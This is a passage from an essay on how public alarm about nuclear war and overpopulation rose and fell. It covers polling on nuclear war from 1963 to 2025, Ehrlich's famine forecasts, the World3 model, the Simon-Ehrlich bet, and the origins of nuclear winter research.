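The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered an influential explanation for public passivity. After interviewing survivors of Hiroshima, he concluded that they coped by deadening their feelings, which he called "psychic numbing". He came to believe that people who merely lived under the threat of nuclear war did the same. He argued that people ordinarily accept their own deaths because they expect to live on through their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war might destroy all of these, and people push the thought out of their minds because it is so hard to bear.

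Boyer found Lifton's idea of numbing suggestive but insufficient. If the threat of annihilation numbs people, it should have numbed them as much in 1960, when they were filling Madison Square Garden, as in 1970. He made the same objection to those who blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors, who had also been powerful throughout, because something constant cannot by itself explain a change. A defender of Lifton could reply that people always tend toward numbness but dramatic events sometimes overcome it. That may be true, but numbing would then explain only why alarm does not last, and its timing would depend on the events.

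Fiske doubted that there was much to explain. Most Americans thought they could do nothing to prevent nuclear war, so they had little reason to dwell on it. She also warned that researchers preoccupied with nuclear war might assume that everyone shared their distress and was suppressing it. Her argument accounts well for the usual low level of worry but, like Lifton's, does little to explain why so many people became active in the late 1950s and stopped after 1963.

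Boyer himself proposes five historical causes. His objection to Lifton provides a way to test them, because any cause of the sudden fall must have been at work in 1963 or early 1964.

The perception that the risk had diminished easily passes this test. The treaty and the thaw in relations came just before interest collapsed, and later agreements kept up the appearance of progress. The loss of immediacy fits too. Once tests moved underground, the news no longer showed mushroom clouds, and people had less reason to worry about fallout in milk. The government also played down civil defence, so fewer sirens and drills reminded people of the danger. As public interest fell, fewer films and novels about nuclear war appeared, which left people with even fewer reminders.

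Most of the other causes Boyer gives came later. Enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power grew from the mid-1960s, and 37 American nuclear plants were running by 1973. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech in 1967 called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" He answered no and did not mention weapons. Boyer thinks such hopes partly offset the fear of the bomb.

He also blames the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which a small circle of experts discussed in jargon and often in secret. Their main public doctrine, deterrence, was reassuring because it held that neither side would attack if the other could always destroy it in return. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, publicised this doctrine most heavily only in 1967, towards the end of his term.

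The Vietnam War clearly drew activists away from nuclear disarmament. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the organisation dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. A few students had already switched in the autumn of 1963, when a disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin began organising against the war. But the major American escalation began only in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union had collapsed.

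Boyer groups Vietnam with the rise of the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, as explanations for the silence. The movement's leading organisation, Students for a Democratic Society, assumed in 1963 that the government was rational enough to avoid nuclear war and turned to other causes. When its organisers went into poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. Vietnam and the New Left help to explain why the silence lasted into the 1970s, but they explain its beginning less convincingly.

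Meyer's more general account fits 1963 well. He objects to Downs's emphasis on fatigue and says that protest declines when political institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. The treaty left the weapons in place but met the movement's simplest demand, and it became much harder to persuade people that they needed to march. Meyer thinks waves begin for a related reason, when experts who are losing an argument inside government appeal to the public for support. Alarm therefore tends to spread when experts are divided, which may not be when the danger is greatest.

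*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's model, found that government organisations are busiest with a problem during or just after the peak of public concern. This timing fits both Meyer's account, in which official action calms people down, and that of Downs, who expected a burst of new programmes at the peak. They disagree about whether those programmes cause the decline in concern. The evidence from 1963 favours Meyer, because hardly anyone had yet faced the costs of disarmament that, on Downs's account, should have put people off.

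### The answer that barely changed

Americans' estimates of how likely a nuclear war was changed little, even as public attention and activism collapsed. In *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (1987), a report for the federal civil defence agency, Jiri Nehnevajsa compared six national surveys spanning 24 years. He converted the answers into an index running from 0, if everyone thought nuclear war very unlikely, to 1, if everyone thought it very likely.

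| Year | Likelihood index | How people could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.456 | Scale from 0 to 10 |
| 1964 | 0.423 | Scale from 0 to 10 |
| 1966 | 0.432 | Scale from 0 to 10 |
| 1972 | 0.415 | Five categories, from "very likely" to "very unlikely" |
| 1978 | 0.469 | The same five categories, shown on a card |
| 1987 | 0.468 | "Likely" or "unlikely" by telephone, with other answers accepted if volunteered |

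The index fell slightly after 1963, but much less than the share of people who named nuclear war as an urgent problem. In 1978, after the subject had been out of fashion for fifteen years, the index was a little higher than in 1963.

The two surveys produced nearly identical averages from quite different sets of answers. Between 1978 and 1987, the share of people who called nuclear war likely rose from 28.7% to 39.1%, while the share who called it unlikely rose from 36.8% to 53.6%. Nehnevajsa thinks both rose mainly because interviewers had stopped offering "50-50" as an answer, which 29.9% of people had chosen in 1978. The average would also fall near the middle if many people had no real opinion and guessed. The surveys show that stated likelihood did not collapse along with salience, but they are too crude to rule out smaller changes.

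Americans did become much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. Fiske reports that about 40% rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% in the early 1980s. Yet 63% of respondents in Nehnevajsa's 1987 survey thought the nation could rebuild afterwards. Many Americans evidently expected to die if a nuclear war happened, but did not expect it to end civilisation for good, so polls about the likelihood of nuclear war overstate belief in prophecies of nuclear doom.

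### The Freeze and the autumn of 1983

The third wave began in the late 1970s. A second arms limitation treaty failed, military spending rose, and officials in the new Reagan administration spoke of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Experts who favoured arms control had lost their influence and turned to the public, as one would expect from Meyer's account. The result was the Nuclear Freeze movement, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop adding to their arsenals.

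About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze. According to Fiske, support for the idea had held firm since 1945, so the movement needed to get people to think about something they already favoured and to believe that their efforts would make a difference. In the studies she reviewed, activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believing that citizens could prevent it.

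Believing that nuclear war is coming does not seem to have the same effect as worrying about it. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, draws on a study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984 that separated "nuclear concern", or frequent worry about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation is likely and humanity will probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students took more interest in politics than others did, while despairing students took less. Campaigners who convince people that they are doomed may therefore lose their support.

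Two media events in the autumn of 1983 show that attention to nuclear war and people's stated expectations of it can diverge. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". On 20 November about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Powell notes that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when this publicity began.

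Researchers had expected the film to have a large effect, and dozens studied it. Fiske's review of their work found that people thought about nuclear war much more after the broadcast, whether or not they had watched it, which suggests that the surrounding publicity mattered more than the film. The effect faded after several weeks. Viewers expected life after an attack to be bleaker than they had before, but they did not think an attack was more likely, and their views on arms control did not change. They did not send large numbers of letters to the White House or Congress, though some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

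Expectations of war fell over the following years. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) reports that in Gallup polls at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more. By 1989 only 29% did. This fall can be reconciled with Nehnevajsa's stable index. Gallup asked about a world war, and Nehnevajsa had no survey between 1978 and 1987, so he would have missed a rise that peaked in 1982 and had faded by 1987. Gallup's later figure also came two years after his last survey, when the Cold War was ending. People's estimates of the likelihood of war can evidently change when relations between the superpowers change enough, though they change much less than salience does.

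The same paper gives a reason to take such answers seriously. In telephone surveys in 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after allowing for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. This is only a correlation, and general pessimism might explain both. But it fits the idea that people save less for a future they may not see, and it suggests that some people who never joined a march still acted on their fear.

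The Freeze movement declined before the danger did. Reagan softened his language and returned to arms talks, while military spending kept rising and NATO placed new missiles in Europe. Meyer argues that the movement still had a large effect, because the renewed talks helped Mikhail Gorbachev carry out the reforms that ended the Cold War. This is hard to prove. Meyer acknowledges that politicians rarely credit protesters, so scholars have to infer the protesters' influence from policy changes that are otherwise hard to explain. Over the following decades, the great powers reduced their arsenals substantially, mostly when few people were demanding it.

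### The partial return since 2022

By the 2020s about 12,000 nuclear weapons remained, held by at least nine countries. Russia's war in Ukraine has reminded people of them, and polls show widespread unease. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,148 American adults between 30 October and 2 November 2025 and found that 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, while 37% thought it unlikely. Just over half believed the chance was greater than ten years earlier, and only 9% believed it was smaller. The share concerned about experiencing a nuclear war themselves was 65%, slightly below the 69% in March 2022, just after the invasion.

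These figures are similar to those from the last great wave of alarm. In a 1983 Gallup poll that Fiske cites, about half of Americans thought a nuclear war within ten years was unlikely, about a quarter thought it fairly likely, and the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion, so between a quarter and a half expected one. YouGov used an online panel and different wording, so small differences mean little, but Americans in 2025 seem to have been at least roughly as pessimistic as they were at the height of the Freeze.

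Expectations of nuclear war differed more by party in 2025. Fiske found that political ideology made surprisingly little difference to beliefs about nuclear war in her day, but in 2025, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected one. The same poll found that 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans had little or no confidence in President Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. People's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war may therefore partly reflect their view of who is president.

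Activism has not come close to returning to its earlier scale. In August 2023, while a successful film about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, protesters marched to a factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for nuclear weapons. Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in the organisers' own photographs.

Landau-Taylor's model describes part of this history well. Most people drifted away from the subject, and no one announced that the danger was over. But the sharpest fall in attention came in 1963, only nine years after the second wave began, and it followed a treaty instead of a string of failed predictions. The expectation of nuclear war has also lasted far longer than the twenty or thirty years he allows, since nearly half of Americans still said they expected one eighty years after Hiroshima. YouGov's respondents were answering direct questions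 about nuclear weapons, so the poll doesn't measure how often they think about them otherwise. About half said they had never considered what they would do in an attack.

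## When a dated prediction fails: overpopulation and resource depletion

Most people who feared nuclear war never named a year for it, so no passing year could prove them wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich did date his prediction of famine, writing in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that during the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The decade ended without such a famine. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, described a possible collapse of population and industry within a century. Only Ehrlich's prediction has clearly failed, since the report described a possibility and its century has not ended, but critics often dismiss both books as failed prophecies.

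A forecast states that an event will happen by a given date, and it is wrong if the event does not. A scenario describes a possible sequence of events to help people think about the future. Its author does not claim that it will come true, so critics can fairly ask only whether its steps are plausible. A conditional warning, such as Attlee's about air warfare, can be proved wrong only if people ignore it. An author can use all three in one chapter, and readers may well remember only the most frightening passage.

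### The famine of the 1970s

Ehrlich was an entomologist at Stanford University, known to colleagues for his research on butterflies and plants. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, readers at first ignored the cheap paperback he published in May 1968. Demand grew the following year, and the publisher reprinted it every month from September 1969 to February 1970. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that the book sold more than two million copies and that Ehrlich appeared more than twenty times on *The Tonight Show*, a popular American television programme.

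Ehrlich wrote that the world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and that of many poor countries every 20 to 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, electricity and doctors in that time just to keep its standard of living from falling. He thought that food production in poor countries was already falling behind and that the United States had used up its surplus grain. He blamed modern medicine and public health for this growth, because they had cut deaths without cutting births. His warning therefore counts as fear of a technology, although few readers would have described it that way.

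In the prologue, Ehrlich forecast unconditionally that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Later in the book, he wrote that optimists thought the present level of misery would last another two decades, while pessimists expected massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised readers to plan as if they were right. That may be sensible planning, but it is a weaker claim than the prologue's. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes a 1967 article in which he put the famines between 1970 and 1985.

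Ehrlich also offered three scenarios, which he called "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, a war in Asia leads China to explode nuclear weapons off the American coast, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, famine and revolution lead to a nuclear war in 1980 that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which was meant to be cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve before rich countries begin a joint recovery programme in 1985. He challenged his readers to write a more optimistic one.

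Calling these "scenarios" only partly excuses him, because he added that they described "the kinds of disasters that will occur". All three included mass death, so he was in effect forecasting a catastrophe, even if he expected the details to be wrong.

Civilisation would probably have survived even a famine that killed hundreds of millions. Ehrlich also warned that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" unless births fell to match deaths, but he gave no date for this. His readers could easily combine this warning with the dated famine prediction and expect the end within ten years.

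### How World3 produces a collapse

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, businessmen and officials. They used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, food production, industrial output, pollution and the stock of nonrenewable resources over more than a century.

Meadows and colleagues' main conclusion was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", and the most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. They added that people could still change course. The book was published in 1972, so the period ends in 2072, after most of the adults who first read it will have died. The warning therefore lacks the near date that the definition of a doom prophecy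 requires, and it cannot yet have failed.

The introduction to *The Limits to Growth* begins with a more urgent warning from U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, that its members had "perhaps ten years left" to begin working together on the arms race, the environment, population and development. That deadline passed around 1980. Because he gave no date for the disaster itself, nobody could tell from later events whether he had been right.

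Growth in the model comes from positive feedback loops, in which an increase causes a further increase. Children grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machines that equip more factories. Both population and industry therefore grow by a percentage each year, and dividing 70 by that percentage gives the doubling time in years. In 1970 the world's population was growing by 2.1% a year, which would double it in 33 years. Industrial output had been growing by 7% a year, which would double it in ten.

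Exponential growth can approach a limit with little warning. Meadows and colleagues illustrated this with a French riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. On the twenty-ninth day it covers only half the pond, and the owner has one day left to act.

*Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) summarises the model's best-known run, the "standard" run, which assumes no major change in how the world works. Population, food and industry grow until resources become scarce. Industry then has to put more of its capital into obtaining resources, leaving less to replace worn-out machines, so its output falls. Farms lose the fertiliser and machinery that industry supplied, and medical services shrink. Eventually the shortage of food and medical care raises the death rate, and the population falls.

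Delays make the fall worse. The population keeps growing for some time after industry peaks, because the many children already born grow up and have children. By the time deaths overtake births, there are far more people than the shrunken economy can feed. If people could adjust their numbers and their industry immediately, the model would approach its limits much more smoothly.

The model in *The Limits to Growth* does not support Ehrlich's claim that nearly every environmental problem can be traced to "too many people". In one run, births equal deaths, so the population stops growing. Income and food per person rise quickly for a while, but industry keeps expanding until it exhausts its resources and collapses. Avoiding collapse in the model requires limiting both population and industrial capital.

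Economists objected mainly to the model's fixed limits. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less, or switch to something else. Technology can also improve by a percentage every year, and if it improves fast enough, growth need not end in collapse. Defenders of the model can reply that new technology takes time to spread, and that some resources, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb waste, usually have no price. The two sides disagree about whether people can adapt faster than they run into limits, and the model cannot settle this because the answer is one of its assumptions.

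Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared later data with four scenarios from an updated version of World3 and judged the model "still prescient". The comparison gives only weak support to the prediction of collapse, because a model that predicts growth followed by collapse will also fit data showing ordinary growth until the peak. Only the decline itself would be strong evidence.

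### What happened to food and population

Ehrlich was nearly right about population. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and 7 billion in 2011, so its population doubled in 43 years instead of the 37 he predicted. He was wrong about how many people the world could feed. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people in the 1970s, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions he predicted.

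| Claim | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people starve | 1970s | Famines killed several million |
| World population reaches about 7 billion | About 2000 | 6.1 billion in 2000, 7 billion in 2011 |
| Britain has 70 million hungry people | 2000 | About 59 million people, and no famine |
| Growth reaches its limits, if trends continue | By 2072 | Undecided |

Ehrlich made the claim about Britain in a 1971 speech that *Population decline* (2024) quotes. Meadows and colleagues made the claim about 7 billion people and overestimated growth only moderately.

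In 2011 the economist David Lam reviewed the previous fifty years in a presidential address to the Population Association of America. He found that many measures of health and welfare had improved while the world added four billion people (recalled in Becker and Lam, 2021, *A Wager on Global Food Prices 2001–2020*). Lam also notes that food production grew faster than population in every region, including sub-Saharan Africa, and that food cost about as much in 2020 as in 1960, after adjusting for inflation.

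Higher crop yields did most to prevent the predicted famine. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could use more fertiliser without falling over, and Asian farmers began planting them in the mid-1960s. Ehrlich wrote that higher yields on existing farmland were the only feasible way to increase food production greatly in the short term, but he did not believe yields could rise fast enough. Trade also helped, because harvests seldom fail everywhere at once and countries with a poor harvest could buy grain from others. Farmers also planted more when prices rose.

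Birth rates fell as well, from about five children per woman worldwide in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half today. Ehrlich explained that parents in industrial countries had wanted fewer children once children became expensive to raise and less useful on the farm, and he accepted that the same change was under way in Taiwan and Korea. But he thought it would be "foolish in the extreme" to count on this happening in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America. Within a few decades birth rates had fallen steeply across most of Asia and Latin America, and more slowly in Africa.

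Falling birth rates explain little about why the predicted famine did not happen in the 1970s, however, because most of the people who needed food in 1975 had already been born when Ehrlich's book came out. Lower fertility made it easier to feed the world in later decades, but only more food and better distribution could have prevented a famine so soon.

According to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, the demographer Ansley Coale implicitly criticised Ehrlich's book in 1968 by pointing out that even half as many Americans could ruin the country's water and air if they dumped waste without restriction. Demographers made such criticisms mostly to one another, while Ehrlich reached the audience of the *Tonight Show*. Not all demographers agreed with Coale, since the prominent demographer Kingsley Davis joined the board of Zero Population Growth, the campaign group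 that Ehrlich had helped to found.

### A wager on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that natural resources would become cheaper. Ehrlich and the scientists John Harte and John Holdren accepted, and they chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

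Simon took the larger risk. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless, but Simon's possible losses had no limit, and he would owe $2,000 if prices tripled. *Better lucky than good* therefore analyses the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something he does not own and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. By 1990 the metals had lost about 58% of their real value, so Simon won and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07.

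The result of the bet depended heavily on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed it with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 84 twenty-five-year periods. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the fifteen worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

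This does not show that metals were steadily becoming scarcer. The 99 periods overlap, so a single price boom can give Ehrlich several wins in a row, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues quote found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century, as well as a bet on the whole century. The average gain can also mislead. If a price falls from 100 to 50 in one decade and returns to 100 in the next, the changes are minus 50% and plus 100%, which average to a gain of 25% even though the price ends where it started.

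Lam learned how much such details matter when he made a similar bet. In 2011 he offered to bet that food would become cheaper, and the demographer Stan Becker accepted. They agreed to compare average real prices in 2011–2020 with those in 2001–2010, betting $200 on each of five food groups. Becker and Lam report that prices tended to fall after 2011, as Lam had expected. But they fell from such a high peak that their average was still 19% above that of the previous decade, and Lam owed Becker $194.

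Metal prices were also a poor test of Ehrlich's best-known prediction, mass famine, because they don't measure food supply and they change with recessions, wars and cartels as well as with scarcity. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets. *Truth Serum*, an essay on a blog about wagers, reports that Simon refused them all because they did not directly concern human welfare. His objection was reasonable, but it applied nearly as well to the five metals he had already bet on. Simon's win showed that Ehrlich had been overconfident about prices in the 1980s, but it proved very little about the next century.

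### Did the alarm prevent the famine?

Some of Ehrlich's defenders argue that people prevented the famine by listening to him. This would make his forecast a self-defeating prophecy, but it would still have been wrong, because he had written that no programme begun in 1968 could prevent the famine. His defenders also need to point to an action that the book helped to prompt.

Farmers were already planting the new crops before Ehrlich's book appeared, so the crops were not a response to it. Governments had also begun to act on population. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India on condition that it speed up its family planning campaign, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. By Ehrlich's figures, US government spending on birth control and family planning was due to rise from $33 million in 1967 to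 $56 million in 1968.

The wider alarm about population, which was older than Ehrlich's book, is easier to defend. He took his title from a pamphlet first issued in 1954, whose publishers had distributed more than two million copies. Fear of famine gave foundations and governments a reason to pay for crop research and contraception, and some of that money probably saved lives. They also had other motives, such as reducing poverty and resisting communism, so it is unknown how much less they would have spent without the alarm.

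The evidence linking the alarm to lower fertility is similarly incomplete. *Population decline* credits Ehrlich's book with encouraging a generation of biologists to study how to regulate human fertility, which may have led to better contraceptives. Some Americans have said that they chose not to have children after reading it, but that cannot explain why birth rates fell in countries where few people had heard of Ehrlich. In Brazil, for example, fertility fell steeply without a national government campaign to reduce births.

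Demographers' estimates for 44 countries give a rough idea of how much family planning could have contributed to the fall in fertility. In a typical country, a little under half of the fall came from parents wanting fewer children. The rest came from fewer unwanted births, where cheap contraceptives would have helped most. Ehrlich deserves little personal credit for this, because he had written that family planning "doesn't work either" and wanted governments to set limits on births instead.

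### Coercion in a good cause

Ehrlich ended his book by comparing his advice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If he was wrong about the danger, Ehrlich wrote, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier". The comparison left out what people would lose if governments followed his advice.

An Indian official, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India to carry out the plan, and to supply India with helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He also wanted population control in the United States, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

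In 1975 the Indian government suspended civil liberties and greatly expanded its sterilisation programme. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* cites an estimate that about six million men were sterilised in one year, after police rounded up candidates for surgery. The article traces the campaign to Ehrlich's book, but Chandrasekhar had already made his proposal, and India's programme was seventeen years old, when the book came out. Ehrlich bears a narrower responsibility for telling a very large audience that compulsion was necessary and humane, which made it easier for foreign governments and donors to tolerate it.

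Ehrlich's advice on food aid could have done even more harm. In *Famine—1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock proposed sorting hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded. Rich countries would give food only to countries that could not manage without it but could still be saved. The Paddocks thought India was probably beyond saving and should get no more food, and Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of their plan. If the United States had done so during a bad harvest, it might have caused the famine he had predicted. India went on to feed more than two and a half times as many people and became the world's biggest exporter of rice.

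### Worry after the deadline

Gallup asked Americans whether they had heard of the great increase in population expected over the next few decades, and whether they were worried about it. The answers did not show worry rising until the early 1970s and then falling, as they should have if people lost their fear of overpopulation when the famine failed to arrive.

| Year | Had heard of it | Worried about it | Worried share of all adults, if Gallup asked only those who had heard |
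|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 75% | 21% | 16% |
| 1965 | Still high | 30% | Below 30% |
| 1992 | 51% | 68% | 35% |
| 1999 | 58% | 48% | 28% |

The last column is needed because Gallup does not state who answered the second question. If everyone did, at least 17% of Americans in 1992 were worried about a forecast they had not heard of until the interviewer mentioned it. That is possible, since the question itself might have alarmed them. If only those who had heard of the forecast answered, worry rose much less than the published percentages suggest.

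Gallup may also have put the question to different groups in different years. If it asked everyone in 1959 and 1965 but only the better informed in 1992 and 1999, the worried share of all adults would have been 21% in 1959, 30% in 1965, 35% in 1992 and 28% in 1999. Even on this least favourable reading, worry was higher in 1992 than before Ehrlich's book, although by 1999 it would have fallen back to roughly its 1965 level.

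Gallup did not repeat the question between 1965 and 1992, so it could have missed an earlier peak. In 1971, when the book was famous, Gallup asked instead about the growth of the American population. It found that 87% considered this growth a problem, but only 54% were concerned and 41% wanted immediate action. These answers suggest that even then many people took the subject less seriously than the campaigners did.

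By 1992 Americans may have associated population growth more with environmental damage than with famine, so the missed deadline may no longer have mattered much to them. Whatever the cause, fewer people knew of the forecast than in 1959, but more of those asked said it worried them. Polls about nuclear war showed a similar gap between attention and stated belief.

In 1963 George Gallup attributed the early lack of worry to a common belief that "nature will take care of things somehow". People were right to expect no catastrophe, but for a poor reason, since plant breeders, farmers and parents prevented it.

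### Ehrlich's replies and the fear of too few people

Ehrlich never accepted that events had refuted his main argument. Forty years after the book appeared, Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who wrote it together, conceded that it had flaws but still considered it "a useful lens" for viewing environmental and food crises. He later said, "We didn't solve the population problem. We just financed it with a credit card ..." a remark reprinted by Population Connection (2026), the successor to Zero Population Growth.

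The serious argument behind the joke is that past success in producing food does not guarantee future success. Modern farming depends on fossil fuels, which warm the climate, and Becker adds that farmers are draining groundwater and that fleets overfish about a third of the world's fish stocks. But this is a new prediction, with a later date and partly different causes, so Ehrlich was still wrong about the 1970s even if it comes true.

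Ehrlich, who had also taken part in the nuclear winter campaign of 1983, died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). The obituaries disagreed about what mattered most in his career. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Kovarik (2026) stressed his belief that scientists have a duty to speak out, while the Washington Examiner called him a "professional misanthrope". In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, Dorling (2026) praised his pioneering work on how species evolve together but wrote that his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. Dorling's assessment is the fairest, because Ehrlich's good science and willingness to warn the public do not excuse the measures he recommended.

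By then many people had begun to fear the opposite problem. *Population decline* projects that the world's population will peak at around 10 billion before the end of the century, and *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* (2024) calls for researchers from several disciplines to study why people are having fewer children. In 2022 the businessman Elon Musk went further, writing that low birth rates threatened civilisation more than global warming did.

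In a rich country without immigration, women must average about 2.1 children for the population to stay stable. If they average 1.4, each generation will be about a third smaller than the last, and the fifth generation after today's will be only about 13% as large. The decline would strain pensions and leave fewer workers to care for the old long before it threatened extinction. But the fear of population decline hardly counts as a technological doom prophecy. Contraceptives make small families easier, but schooling, city life and parents' own wishes matter too, and the worst effects would come after most people alive today have died.

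Such calculations also assume that birth rates will stay the same for more than a century. Ehrlich made the same kind of calculation in 1968, finding that at the growth rate of the time the Earth would hold sixty million billion people in about 900 years. He called the assumption absurd, and the growth rate began to fall within a few years.

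## When the expected cause changes but the expected collapse does not

Paul Ehrlich kept his forecast of disaster but changed its cause when he joked that humanity had paid for its food with a credit card issued by the atmosphere. Landau-Taylor thinks whole societies do the same. He argues in Palladium that fears of nuclear war moved from radiation to nuclear winter "when a new justification was needed", and that fears about industry moved from pollution to global warming in much the same way. He suspects the second change comes from a "deeper spiritual conviction", shared by many, that industry must end in ruin. If he is right, refuting one mechanism achieves little, because believers will find another.

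### Telling a swap from a revision

It can be reasonable to keep a conclusion after changing the explanation for it. Nineteenth-century doctors blamed cholera first on foul air and later on bacteria in the water, but they were right throughout that filthy districts were deadly. Three questions help distinguish this kind of correction from a belief that no evidence can change.

When the expected cause of collapse changes, it matters whether the researchers who found the new mechanism were studying something else or had no stake in the old conclusion, because people who look for a new way for the world to end will usually find a candidate. It also matters whether those who taught the old mechanism withdrew it when the evidence turned against it. If the old mechanism still holds, they need not withdraw it, since a danger can have several causes.

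Finally, we can check whether forecasters became less confident when an expected cause was ruled out. Suppose someone thinks a nuclear war has a 30% chance of ending civilisation through fallout and, independently, a 20% chance of doing so through cold. The combined chance is 44%. If this person learns that fallout cannot end civilisation, the figure should drop to 20%. If it stays at 44%, the belief did not depend on fallout. Confidence can reasonably rise again when evidence for another mechanism appears, so it matters whether that evidence came before the rise.

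These questions are easier to ask of one scientist than of a whole public. The people who feared fallout in the 1950s and those who feared nuclear winter in the 1980s were partly different people, and when new people give their own reasons for fear, it can look as if the same people have changed their excuse.

### From blast to fallout

In 1945 people expected atomic bombs to end civilisation by blowing up cities. More careful thinkers saw that this would kill an enormous number of people but not end the world. On an American radio programme on 26 February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described a weapon that might end the world.

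A hydrogen bomb releases many neutrons. If its makers surround it with ordinary cobalt, the cobalt absorbs neutrons and becomes cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity in about five years. People can shelter from ordinary fallout in a cellar because most of the danger passes within days or weeks. Hardly anyone could shelter for the years that cobalt-60 remains dangerous, and in that time the wind could carry the dust around the world. Szilard described this "cobalt bomb" to show that weapons would soon be able to end human life, not because he wanted anyone to build it.

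The weakest assumption is that the dust would spread evenly. Landau-Taylor argues that weather would scatter it so unevenly that covering the whole globe is effectively impossible. There is also no firm evidence that any country has built such a bomb. The fear of a permanently poisoned Earth still lasted for a decade or two.

Szilard's idea was hardly independent of the expected collapse, because he was looking for a weapon that could kill everyone. But nobody had been looking for ordinary fallout, which reached people's food after weapons tests. The public fear of the 1950s therefore combined a real, measured hazard with a hypothetical doomsday weapon. The older fear of blast was still justified, since the bombs could still destroy cities. The claim that fallout would kill all life faded, and few believers publicly admitted they had been wrong.

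### How smoke could bring on winter

Powell traces the research behind nuclear winter to 1971, when the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars during a dust storm that covered the planet. Its instruments found the air warmer than usual and the ground much colder, because the dust was absorbing sunlight before it reached the ground. Carl Sagan, who worked on the mission, and two colleagues began to study whether volcanic dust could do the same on Earth. In 1980 other scientists proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs by filling the air with dust, and the next year Sagan's group began studying dust from nuclear explosions.

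The idea of smoke came from two chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, whom the journal *Ambio* had invited to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. They calculated in 1982 that fires would put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half of the northern hemisphere and cut noon sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a research review that Congress ordered.

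Sagan's group added this smoke to its own calculations and published the results in *Science* in December 1983. The group became known as TTAPS, from the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, more than half of it from cities and suburbs. Temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents fell by about 35°C, to around −23°C, although the group thought warmth from the oceans would reduce the fall by 30%.

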